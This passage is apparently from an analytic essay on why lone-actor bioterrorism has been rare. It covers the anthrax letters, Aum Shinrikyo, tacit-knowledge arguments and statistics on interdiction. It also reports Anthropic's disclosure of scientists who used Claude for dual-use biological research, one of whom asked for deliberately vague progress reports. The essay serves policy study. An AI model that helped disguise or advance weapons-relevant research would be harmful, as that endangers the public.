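In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax from New Jersey to news organisations and to US senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. The dead were a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut. Only the photo editor worked for a likely target. About 30,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and the Washington sorting office where the postal workers were infected stayed shut for more than two years.

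The 2001 anthrax letters contained phrases such as "Death to America", and many people first suspected al-Qaeda or Iraq. The FBI then spent years investigating the wrong man, a former government scientist named Steven Hatfill. The government eventually cleared him and paid $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit. By 2008 investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, who had long worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself that July. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

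Investigators based part of their case against Ivins on genetic evidence, which matched the anthrax in the letters to a flask in his keeping. They also relied on his late hours alone in the laboratory before the mailings, his mental state, and behaviour they considered an attempt to mislead them. However, colleagues had access to the same material, and some never believed he did it.

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the laboratory work. The Academies' committee reported in February 2011, a year after the case closed. It found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it, and that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or what particular skills the sender had needed. The committee did not judge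 whether Ivins was guilty, and the Justice Department replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

The 2001 anthrax letters are awkward for sceptics of the lone-actor threat because they show that one person can carry out a biological attack. The sender apparently had no accomplices, killed people in several states, shut down part of the Senate and escaped identification for years. If the official account is right, no police force was close to stopping him beforehand. He also warned recipients of the danger in the letters, which suggests that he was not trying to kill as many people as possible, so the toll of five may understate what he could have done.

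The 2001 anthrax letters are also weak evidence for the internet-era forecasts. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI held responsible, had spent his career learning to work with the organism, and his employer provided the laboratory, the material and permission to use both. He did not need to find any of this online. Doubts about his guilt weaken this point only a little, because only a limited number of laboratories held the strain used in the letters, which suggests that whoever sent them had access to one.

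The attack may not even have been terrorism as Carus defines it. Investigators thought Ivins feared for the future of a vaccine programme he had worked on for much of his career, and hoped a scare would save it. That motive is personal, which would make the letters a biocrime even though they used the language of terrorism.

### Toxin letters and small plots

The lone-actor cases since then have mostly been much smaller. Typically, someone obtains or tries to make a small amount of a toxin, and police arrest them after they mail it to a public figure or tell the wrong person about it. A Mississippi man mailed a toxin to President Obama in 2013 to frame a local rival. A month later, a Texas actress sent similar letters to Obama and the mayor of New York and tried to frame her husband. A Canadian woman mailed a toxin to President Trump in 2020. The letters injured no one, and American courts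 sentenced the three senders to between 18 and 25 years in prison.

Ideological cases tend to end even earlier, with an arrest before any attack, as in Cologne in 2018. In 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor on suspicion of preparing a toxin. He had medical training and, if his alleged links to an Islamic State affiliate are real, was not entirely alone.

These cases show that some people in the internet era wanted to use biology as a weapon and took steps towards it. But a toxin in an envelope threatens only whoever opens it and perhaps a few people nearby. The senders did not come close to causing mass casualties, even if the threshold is set at ten, and some of them may not have expected to kill anyone. The cases also did not become steadily more common as the tools spread. POICN lists only 11 biological incidents after 2012, all small.

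As of early December 2026, the 2001 letters are still the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s on which compilers generally agree.

### Five scientists and Claude

The newest evidence comes from the AI company Anthropic rather than the police. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which people used the company's model Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

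All five cases concern professional research. The first began with a grant application for experiments that civilian researchers planned to carry out at a military institute and that could have made a virus more dangerous. In the second, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The third was a grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system, and Claude drafted all of it in about an hour. The last two researchers studied venoms and toxins, largely with the stated goal of developing medicines, and one asked Claude to keep his progress reports vague about what he was studying.

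Anthropic banned the accounts it had identified, but it calls the users working scientists and writes that "we do not assert that they intended harm". It takes the cases as evidence of research with both peaceful and military uses by scientists connected to states it worries about, "not of the imminence" of biological threats. The headlines were less careful. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* kept the word "possible", but Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presented the weapons research as fact.

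Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the Times that nobody had announced a plan to build a weapon and kill everybody, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced." *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) also stresses that intent is hard to determine when the same work can serve a vaccine or a weapon.

Anthropic suspects the users because of the subject of their research, the institutions behind it and their secrecy. The secrecy is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic does not offer its service where these users were, so they had to hide their locations even if they only wanted help with a cancer drug. The request for vague progress reports is harder to explain this way, though scientists also hide results from competitors, and states hide research for many reasons. Anthropic adds that a capable weapons developer would make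 his questions look innocent, and that some researchers in the Soviet biological weapons programme did not know what their work was for. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that nobody can tell a harmless scientist from a careful weapons developer using a transcript that shows no sign of malice.

How much Claude helped also varied. In the second case, Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be mainly clerical. Claude contributed more to the grant application in the third case, but the applicant's laboratory already had high-containment facilities. Writing an application faster does not give anyone the ability to do the experiments, which these people apparently already had.

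None of the five cases would appear in any of the databases above, since none involved an attack, threat or known plot. They are also very weak evidence about lone amateurs. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and its filters are meant above all to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, so an untrained person with bad intentions might have received a refusal and done nothing notable enough to publish. Outsiders cannot check the details because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

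### What the record leaves out

All these counts rely on public sources, so they may miss attempts that intelligence agencies have never disclosed. Press coverage also varies by country. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims* warns that the Global Terrorism Database, which START compiles from media reports, probably misses some attacks in countries that restrict the press. The United States accounts for 118 of the 565 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear events that Tin and colleagues analysed, more than twice as many as any other country. Some of that lead may arise because American newspapers and prosecutors bring more cases to light.

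A failed biological attack can also go unnoticed more easily than a failed bombing, because if nobody falls ill there may be nothing to find. The public learned of the failed biological attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo only after police investigated it for a chemical one. Successful attacks can also be hard to recognise. Health officials in Oregon initially blamed the 1984 outbreak, which made 751 people ill, on poor hygiene among restaurant workers, and about a year passed before the group's leader accused some of his followers. If an attack of that size could pass for an accident, one by a lone actor that made three people ill might never be recorded.

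Plots usually enter the record only when the police find them. In 2015 a British court convicted a man who had tried to buy a toxin from a seller who was actually an undercover FBI agent. Without the agent there would have been no case to count, and perhaps no toxin for sale. More undercover work therefore produces more recorded plots even if the number of plotters stays the same. The police may also stop some plotters without a trial or a news story, which leaves those plots out of the record.

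These gaps affect some conclusions much more than others. An attack that killed thousands would be very hard to miss, although people might argue for years about whether it was deliberate. The number of attempts and the proportion that failed are far less certain. Two hundred unknown people may have tried and given up at the first difficulty, or hardly anyone may have tried beyond the few the police caught.

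## The view that skill and organisation were the barrier

People who hold this view think the forecasters were right that information would spread but overestimated how much it would help. Much of what people in a good laboratory know is never written down, so it could not spread over the internet. They argue that the rest of the difficulty is getting people to work together well for years, usually in secret.

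### From Polanyi to the bomb

The idea of tacit knowledge began as an argument about scientific freedom. If scientists cannot fully state what they know, no ministry can plan their work for them. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) traces the interest of Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, to his fear of what states, above all Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia, were doing to science.

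In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied the idea in laboratories by following British research groups that were trying to build a new type of laser. No group succeeded using published papers alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who already had a working laser, though some groups with such contact still failed.

Collins later studied a dispute about sapphire. Soviet physicists had reported such high measurements of its quality that some Western colleagues suspected them of making the numbers up. After the Cold War, a Russian physicist visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method, which involved hanging the crystal from a greased thread. The British had been using animal fat, but the visitor ran the thread behind his ear to pick up oil from his skin. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University,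 tells the story in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She says the British then needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results, although the trick can be described in one sentence. The visit had also shown them that the results were possible, and she thinks people persist through failure much longer when they know success is possible.

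Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the argument to weapons in 1995. They interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and found that they relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing, which newcomers learned mostly by working beside them. Countries that knew a good deal about earlier bombs still had to repeat much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If testing stopped and the experienced designers retired without successors, the documents would survive, but a later generation would have to rediscover some of the skill.

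Something like this happened on a small scale in the early 2000s, when the US government tried to resume making a material for its Trident warheads after many of the specialists had retired. The attempt ran into trouble and costs rose (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, which recounts the episode, is a set of reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the fullest statement of the view.

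### What a recipe leaves out

People in this debate usually distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge, and the internet does not affect them equally.

**Weak tacit knowledge** is knowledge that someone could write down but hasn't. A grandmother's cake recipe may not mention that her oven runs hot, because she has forgotten that this is unusual. Sometimes an author leaves out a detail to keep it secret or because they never noticed doing anything unusual. Once somebody notices the gap, a one-line online comment can fill it.

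**Somatic tacit knowledge** is physical skill, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. People learn it mostly through practice. Explanation helps a little, but a physicist who can explain exactly how a bicycle stays upright may still not be able to ride one.

**Communal tacit knowledge** belongs to a group, and no member has all of it. In a busy restaurant kitchen the cooks know who needs what and when, and who will notice if the fish is late. A rival who hires away the best cook does not get the kitchen. (Collins's own third category, which he calls collective, is slightly different. It covers what people absorb by living in a society, such as how to ride that bicycle in traffic.)

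The internet should therefore erode weak tacit knowledge first. Revill and Jefferson (2014) argue that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge, but that ignoring the rest distorts people's view of the threat. Somatic knowledge still requires practice, and a lone actor has no group and therefore no communal knowledge.

### Four hundred pages

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the mistake begins with the kind of comparison Joy drew between nuclear weapons and biology. In her account, analysts learned from nuclear weapons to watch for materials, saw that the materials for biological weapons were easier to get, and concluded that the weapons were easy to make. She accepts that materials are the smaller obstacle, but denies that the necessary knowledge is easy to acquire.

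Her evidence comes largely from interviews with scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes. She conducted the interviews together with Kathleen Vogel, whose criticism of the "biotech revolution" frame grew out of similar research. In one interview, soon after the anthrax letters, she asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon. He said that of course it was easy. She then asked him to go through the work stage by stage, and at each one he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, or another specialist they would need. By the end he had decided that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted in the same way.

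This story illustrates well how experts forget what they know, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the task is. People who go through any task in detail tend to find it harder than they first thought, and the scientist listed what his own programme had used, which may be more than the minimum.

Attempts to repeat work elsewhere are better evidence. In one Soviet case described in the Hear This Idea interview, an institute that had developed a weapon sent another institute a sample and 400 pages of documentation. The recipients, professionals in the same state programme, tried for two years to reproduce the weapon and failed. The original developers then came to help in person, but it still took another three years, and the result differed from the original because the staff had to adapt the work to a new place.

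Experienced scientists also needed years to learn weapons work. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union recruited leading civilian virologists for a new institute, and they took about five years to learn the work even with weapons specialists training them. Veterans of the American programme, which had started from nothing, said they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

Vogel found similar problems in open civilian science. She studied a 2002 virus experiment that many commentators had considered a blueprint for terrorists, and learned that it depended on a mundane preparatory step that some people in the laboratory did much better than others. A Belgian postdoctoral researcher spent about a year there learning the step and eventually succeeded, but could not do it in his own laboratory after he returned home.

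### Managers, rivals and informers

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that organisation mattered as much as science. People pass on tacit knowledge by working near each other, trusting each other and staying long enough for the learning to accumulate. A weapons programme makes all of this harder, and secrecy makes it harder still, a point Ouagrham-Gormley made in the paper *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012) before publishing the book.

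She puts Soviet spending at about $35 billion over some sixty years. The programme produced weapons, but by the 1960s it had got no further than the American one despite a twenty-year head start, and in its last two decades it failed to produce the new generation of weapons it sought. To keep the work secret, the authorities divided it among institutes that could not communicate freely, so solutions found at one often did not reach the others. Party officials and the KGB interfered in scientific questions, and staff who feared punishment for failure sometimes falsified results.

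Iraq's programme was much smaller. It began with some competent scientists, though their expertise did not match the work, and the regime replaced many of them with people it considered loyal. A secret programme needs people who will not talk, but they may not be good at the work. Violent political interference and repeated interruptions further damaged the programme, and Iraq never produced a working weapon by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's definition.

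On this view, the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons, had an unexpected benefit. Critics complain that it has no inspectors and merely drove programmes underground. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees that it drove them underground, but thinks that working in secret made them worse at science.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a lone actor, who has no rivals to hide results from and no dictator to please. The organisational half of the theory explains why states and cults achieved so little with the money they spent, but the only part of it that could have stopped individuals is the lack of anyone to learn from.

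### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented test outside governments is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that had much of what the forecasters thought an attacker would need. The main source is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about biology before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical attacks, which had hurt people. Nobody can fully repeat this research, because Japan executed the cult's leader and twelve followers in 2018, including the head of the biological programme.

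Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. It had about 4,000 members by 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in three foreign countries. Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), says it raised hundreds of millions of dollars in donations and often recruited from among Japan's brightest graduates. It spent millions on unconventional weapons, including, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's estimate, about $10 million on biological weapons over six years.

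Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a physician. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes, while ordinary followers staffed the facilities, probably often without knowing what they were for.

The cult had already killed several people when it ran for parliament in 1990 and lost humiliatingly. Asahara, who had been predicting an apocalypse for years, then decided to bring it about and ordered his followers to acquire a toxin. That same year they released what they had made near two American naval bases, an international airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice.

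In the autumn, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the cult thought a raid was imminent and dismantled its facilities. It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in 1993 also went back to the toxin. More attacks followed and also failed. Neighbours of one building complained about the smell, and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Several members had accidentally exposed themselves to the cult's own products and suffered no harm.

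Weak expertise, poor organisation and secrecy all contributed. Endo's training did not fit the work he was doing, and he lacked practical experience with the kind of organism involved. Asahara changed priorities on a whim. His followers were also pursuing plasma guns and earthquake machines, and they gave technical obstacles little attention before moving on. Like staff in the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, they had reason to fear reporting failure. To preserve secrecy, they abandoned facilities when they wrongly expected a raid, and they lost some of their know-how when they moved operations out of Tokyo.

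Aum's chemical and biological programmes can be roughly compared because they shared a leader, funding and a need for secrecy. The chemical programme killed 13 people in the subway attack. When Danzig presented the study, he said that biology takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a suitably trained chemist can follow the recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The tacit-knowledge view would predict this difference. But the cult's chemists were better trained for their task than Endo was for his, so the comparison is partly between people as well as fields.

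Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, had already concluded that resources, dedication and motivation were not enough. Bleek is more cautious. He thinks the failure had so many sufficient causes that correcting any one of them would probably not have saved the programme, which also means nobody can say that a lack of tacit knowledge was the decisive one. He blames bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that later groups may be less inept. Asahara came to suspect that Americans were saying these weapons were easy to make in order to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

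### Is a general's weapon the right yardstick?

Jacques Hymans, who studies nuclear proliferation, reviewed Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues. He mostly admires it, and calls the lone terrorist with a weapon of mass destruction in the basement a "complete Hollywood fantasy". But he also raises what may be the most serious difficulty for her argument. Armies want a weapon with predictable effects that hits a chosen target and spares their own troops. Someone who only wants to kill may not care about any of that, so a programme that fails to meet military requirements can still be extremely dangerous.

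Hymans's example is Sverdlovsk, where anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. He thinks tens of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviets had not yet finished developing the weapon.

She replies that Sverdlovsk was an accident, and that an agent is not a weapon until its makers have developed and tested the whole system. She defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when someone uses it, not one that meets military requirements, and she counts both superpowers as having succeeded. This answers the charge that she set a military standard, but it does not quite answer Hymans, since an unfinished product had already killed dozens of people by accident. His example has limited force, though, because the product came from a large state facility with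 decades of experience behind it. Sverdlovsk shows that the final stages of development may matter less to a terrorist than to an army, but it is little evidence of whether a beginner could complete the earlier stages.

Whether the smaller cases count as failures also depends on the standard used. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts South Africa's programme as a failure, but Hymans points out that it carried out its main assignment, which was to supply poisons for assassinations.

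### Eight causes and five cases

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has about eight factors, including management style, the social setting, foreign help and the state of the economy. She applies it to five programmes: those of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and Aum. Because there are more factors than cases, some combination of factors will fit almost any outcome. Political interference hurt the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, for instance, but South Africa's director had complete freedom and used it to enrich himself.

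Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, wanted a table scoring every case on every factor. She answered that a table would oversimplify how the factors interact. That may be true, but it leaves the theory hard to test. Montgomery also argues that the Soviet programme was so badly run that it is a poor guide to which difficulties come from the biology itself. Its failures may have come from the Soviet system instead.

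The sample is also small. If three similar groups each had a 63 percent chance of success, all three would still fail about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Three failures therefore cannot rule out even fairly good odds of success, and Iraq, South Africa and Aum were not very similar.

The record outside governments is smaller still. Bleek counts only two known non-state efforts to make and release biological weapons of the type Aum attempted: Aum's own and the 2001 letters. These cases fit the theory fairly well. Aum had millions of dollars but the wrong skills, and its biological attacks harmed nobody. The letters killed five people and, if the official account is right, were the work of one specialist with a salary and a laboratory. But two cases are weak evidence, and they also give a success rate of one in two.

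### Small teams that managed

Some small teams have done better than the theory would suggest. The Rajneeshees, directed by a nurse and with far less money than Aum, made 751 people ill. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left them out of her book because, she says, they caused localised contamination and did not develop a mass-casualty weapon. But theirs was a mass-casualty attack if the threshold is a hundred people ill, and excluding the largest bioterrorist attack on record makes success look rarer. Her better defence is that they were attempting something much more modest than killing thousands, and nobody died. The barrier she describes seems to be low for making people sick and much higher for the kind of attack the forecasters predicted.

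In 2018 a small team at a Canadian university reported that it had rebuilt an extinct animal virus on an ordinary research budget, and commentators took this as proof that such work no longer needed a state's backing. Those who see skill as the barrier reply that the team was small but skilled, as its lead scientist had worked on that family of viruses for decades.

The most awkward case for this view comes from nuclear weapons, the field where the modern argument began. From 1964 to 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California had a few young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb from public sources, and its experts judged their design credible. MacKenzie and Spinardi's designers would presumably have said this was very hard. However, the young physicists all had doctorates, and they produced only a design. Whenever they proposed an experiment, laboratory staff told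 them how it would have turned out, so they never had to deal with one that failed for no visible reason.

Each of these replies is fair, but together they risk circularity by inferring people's skill from the outcome it is meant to explain. Avoiding this requires measuring people's training before they start and then seeing how they do, which experimenters can arrange but historians cannot.

### What ought to matter, and what ought not to

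If this view is right, publishing more information should change little by itself. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposed restricting publication of two influenza experiments in 2011 and 2012, when many officials feared the papers would serve as instructions. One of the studies took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and its journal article was eight pages long. She thought the article was of little use to anyone without the researchers' experience.

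If skill was the barrier, hands-on training, a patient mentor or a year in a good laboratory should make a large difference. Whether AI can replace the mentor is a separate question. A trained biologist who turns to violence should also worry the police more than an amateur who has downloaded every paper on the subject. The Graham-Talent commission gave similar advice in 2008.

On this view, teams should matter more than individuals. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they would not sell their skills abroad. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley at first thought this sensible, but later concluded that at some institutes it had kept whole teams together on related work and so preserved communal knowledge that would otherwise have faded. Vogel studies the same programme in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons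 Development* and argues that governments poorly understood how such knowledge moves between people. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, a recent restatement of the view, recommends making expertise harder to acquire and combine, instead of regulating each new technology by default.

Information and training are harder to separate than these predictions suggest. The host of Hear This Idea suggested to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that the internet also helps people take courses, find suppliers and apply to laboratories. Someone who first reads about biology online may later train in a laboratory under a supervisor. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the value of information always depends on the person using it, and that Libya, for example, obtained designs for a nuclear weapon but lacked the expertise to build one. That is true of Libya, but over twenty-five years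 many curious readers will have become competent biologists, some with the internet's help.

American universities alone have awarded well over 100,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences since 2000. Many of these people have the hands-on experience and years of work beside experts that, on this theory, would-be attackers lack, and some have access to excellent laboratories. If skill were the only barrier, attacks should have become more common as the number of skilled people grew. A lack of skill may well have stopped Endo, but it does not explain why nearly everyone with more skill than him has refrained.

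## The view that few people tried and some were stopped

The second explanation for the missing attacks starts with motive, which could also explain why people with the necessary skills have refrained. Hardly anyone wants to kill strangers in large numbers, most of those who do would rather use a gun or a bomb, and the police catch some of the rest. On this view, the forecasters' mistake was the last step of their argument, that someone in a large enough group will want to carry out an attack.

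This explanation makes two claims, that few people chose to attempt an attack and that police stopped some of those who did. The claims are in slight tension, because the more plots police stopped, the more people must have tried.

### What a terrorist would want it for

Scholars of terrorism usually treat violence as a means to an end, so they ask what a biological weapon would add. A 2024 account of the strategic logic of bioterrorism lists four possible ends: mobilization, intimidation, attrition and annihilation.

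Mobilization means winning attention, recruits and support for a cause. In a well-known 2006 list of terrorist strategies, the political scientists Kydd and Walter define intimidation as convincing a population that the terrorists can punish disobedience and that the government is too weak to stop them. They define attrition as persuading an enemy that it will suffer heavily if it continues some policy. Annihilation means destroying one enemy, or nearly everybody, as an end in itself.

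Biological weapons are poorly suited to mobilizing supporters or intimidating people. They are harder to get and use than conventional weapons. They are also likely to turn the public against whoever used them, which matters to a group that needs recruits, and a contagious disease might infect potential recruits too. Intimidation requires the victims to know that somebody attacked them, but the Rajneeshees' attack was attributed to poor restaurant hygiene for about a year.

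There are exceptions, but they tend to be mild. In 1981 a Scottish group calling itself Dark Harvest demanded the cleanup of an island that the British government had contaminated with anthrax in wartime tests, and left soil from the island outside a government research centre. The newspapers covered the story enthusiastically, and groups seeking to mobilize support had little need for a more dangerous use of biology than this. Nobody fell ill, and the government decontaminated the island a few years later.

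Extremists who seek attrition or annihilation may find conventional weapons too weak. Al-Qaeda, which wanted to make American policy too damaging to sustain, had a small anthrax project until the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan and a series of arrests ended it. Aum wanted an apocalypse. In the early 1970s, a Chicago group called RISE, led by two college students, planned to kill most of humanity and repopulate the earth with the enlightened, but some of its recruits went to the authorities. The 2024 account concludes that extremists with these aims have more reason to turn to biology, and that the incentive grows as the technical barriers fall.

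A lone actor has no movement to build and can hardly sustain a campaign of attrition, which leaves annihilation as the aim that most favours biology. Very few people hold that aim. However, the fear of losing followers in a backlash, which restrains organisations, may not restrain someone who has none. The four aims also leave out private motives such as revenge, money and delusion, which is a serious omission for lone actors.

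### Who went looking

McCann's *Outbreak* (2024, first published online in 2022) is the largest statistical study of who pursues biological weapons. Most earlier work either examined a few cases in detail or grouped biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. McCann combined START's POICN database with other terrorism databases to include both individuals and groups that had pursued such weapons and those that had used only conventional ones. Without the conventional cases, a researcher could describe those who chose biological weapons but couldn't say how they differ from other terrorists.

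He then ran several logistic regressions on the years 1990 to 2016. A logistic regression estimates how characteristics of an actor change the odds of an outcome, here the pursuit of a biological weapon:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of pursuit, each x is a characteristic, such as whether the actor is an individual or holds a religious ideology, and each b measures how much that characteristic matters with the others held constant. A b of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, which would raise a 1 percent chance of pursuing biology to about 2 percent. Pursuit can therefore remain very unlikely even when a predictor is strong.

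The type of actor and its ideology seemed to matter most. Across McCann's wider set of measures, religious actors, especially Islamist ones, were the most active and lethal. Pursuit was less common in countries with more ethnic fractionalization (the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups). Measures of governance were also negatively related to pursuit, but not consistently.

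The great majority of the lone actors in McCann's data were American, so McCann could not put "individual" and "North America" in the same model. The study therefore can't fully separate the effect of acting alone from the effect of living in the United States, where courts and newspapers make such people unusually easy to find.

Two articles in the same 2014 issue of *Terrorism and Political Violence* had already studied lone actors. In *An Army of One*, Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson assessed how "lone wolves" and small autonomous cells had pursued and used unconventional weapons. P. D. Ellis examined what such people could do and how governments could respond. Both articles treat people outside organisations as a separate problem, which makes sense because the strategies described above are mostly those of organisations.

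Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, describes a START database of 541 identified people who used or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons between 1932 and 2024. Of these, 184 acted alone, and only 27 of those had a known ideology. Another 136 had criminal motives, and the motives of the remaining 21 are unknown. Of the 168 Islamists in the database, 11 acted alone.

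The criminals were also more dangerous. Twelve individuals killed at least five people each, 203 in all, and all twelve had criminal motives. Only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. Most people in the database used chemicals, so it provides little evidence about biological attacks in particular. But a search that looks only at extremists would probably miss most lone attackers, and ideologues appear to be a small minority of the few people who use unconventional weapons alone.

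### The simpler weapon

**Substitution** means settling for one thing when another is hard to get. Attackers who substitute usually choose guns, bombs or vehicles, for the practical reasons Olvera gives.

A plotter choosing a weapon has to consider the chance of failure, which the popular ranking of weapons leaves out. Suppose a conventional attack has an 80 percent chance of killing ten people and a biological one has a 1 percent chance of killing a thousand. The biological attack has the higher average toll, ten deaths against eight. But the plotter gets only one attempt, and if he chooses the biological attack, there is a 99 percent chance that he kills no one, and he may well go to prison. He should prefer it only if he sees almost no value in killing ten people compared with killing a thousand.

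There is some direct evidence that plotters switch to conventional weapons. Binder found 32 plots involving unconventional weapons that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and 12 of them (37.5 percent) led to a conventional plot. For example, a couple in Britain planned to use a toxin in 2016 and then turned to a bomb. Binder thinks that many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first considered an unconventional weapon and dropped the idea without leaving a trace, although nobody has shown this.

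The 37.5 percent figure may overstate how common switching is among abandoned plots. A plotter who gives up on a toxin and plans nothing else may never come to anyone's attention, while one who moves on to a bomb gives the police a second chance to catch him. Plotters can also switch from bombs to chemicals. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plot, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and went back to chemicals before the police stopped it.

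Even among plots involving unconventional weapons, those with biological agents were less likely than those with chemical agents to reach an attack or attempted attack. By Binder's percentages, about 132 of the 593 ideological incidents since 1990 involved a biological agent, and only 28 of those, roughly one in five, got that far with one. For chemical agents, the share was about half. Plotters explored both kinds in 51 incidents, so some of the difference probably comes from people who considered biological agents and then chose chemical ones.

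Substitution also means that preventing a biological plot doesn't necessarily save anyone. Binder raises the possibility that a government might do better not to push plotters from unconventional weapons towards conventional ones, because the conventional plot could be more likely to succeed. A plotter still struggling to make a weapon he doesn't understand has at least not switched to a rifle. A security service would have to be very confident to act on this, but the logic is sound as long as the unconventional plot really is hopeless.

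### How plots come to light

START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction* describes a 2024 talk in which Binder reported 308 failed or abandoned plots involving unconventional weapons since 1990, compared with 283 attacks. These figures support the case for interdiction, but "failed or abandoned" covers plots that collapsed by themselves as well as those the police broke up, so the police did not stop all 308.

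It is also unclear how the police find these plots. In an earlier article, *CBRN Terrorism Interdictions (1990-2016) and Areas for Future Inquiry*, McCann found that successful interdictions often came from searches and surveillance, and that in other cases the reasons were unknown. Binder stressed that many plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and few through informants, undercover agents or stings. He suspects that many of the searches followed tip-offs from electronic surveillance that the authorities preferred not to mention.

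Officers keep discovering plots by chance, so there are presumably others they never discover. Since hardly any biological attacks have followed, most of those undiscovered plots must have come to nothing without police intervention. This is evidence that plotters lacked the skill or changed their minds, rather than evidence of good policing.

The length of a plot probably matters as well. Clark and Guarrieri (2021), in *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process*, treat a plot as a series of stages at which the plotter may go on, give up or get caught, each with some probability, and they find that the outcome is related to the type of perpetrator and weapon. Even a small monthly chance of discovery adds up over a long plot. If the chance is 5 percent a month, a two-month plot escapes notice about 90 percent of the time (0.95² ≈ 0.90), but a two-year plot only 29 percent of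 the time (0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.29). A project that needs long practice and repeated attempts therefore carries a risk that a shooting doesn't. A lone plotter can't be exposed by a frightened accomplice, as RISE was, but can still be exposed by suppliers, neighbours or people they talk to online.

Controls on dangerous agents also make attacks harder. In 1995 an Ohio man with white supremacist connections obtained dangerous bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, which became suspicious and alerted the authorities. Prosecutors could convict him only of fraud, because having the bacteria was not a crime. Congress tightened the rules on transfers the next year. After the anthrax letters, it also restricted possession and required background checks for people who work with listed agents. These controls target outsiders and insiders with a record. If Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the controls would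 have done much less to stop him, because his employer had given him access.

It is hard to tell how many attacks the controls have prevented, because someone who reads about the rules and gives up doesn't appear in any database.

### Cologne, 2018

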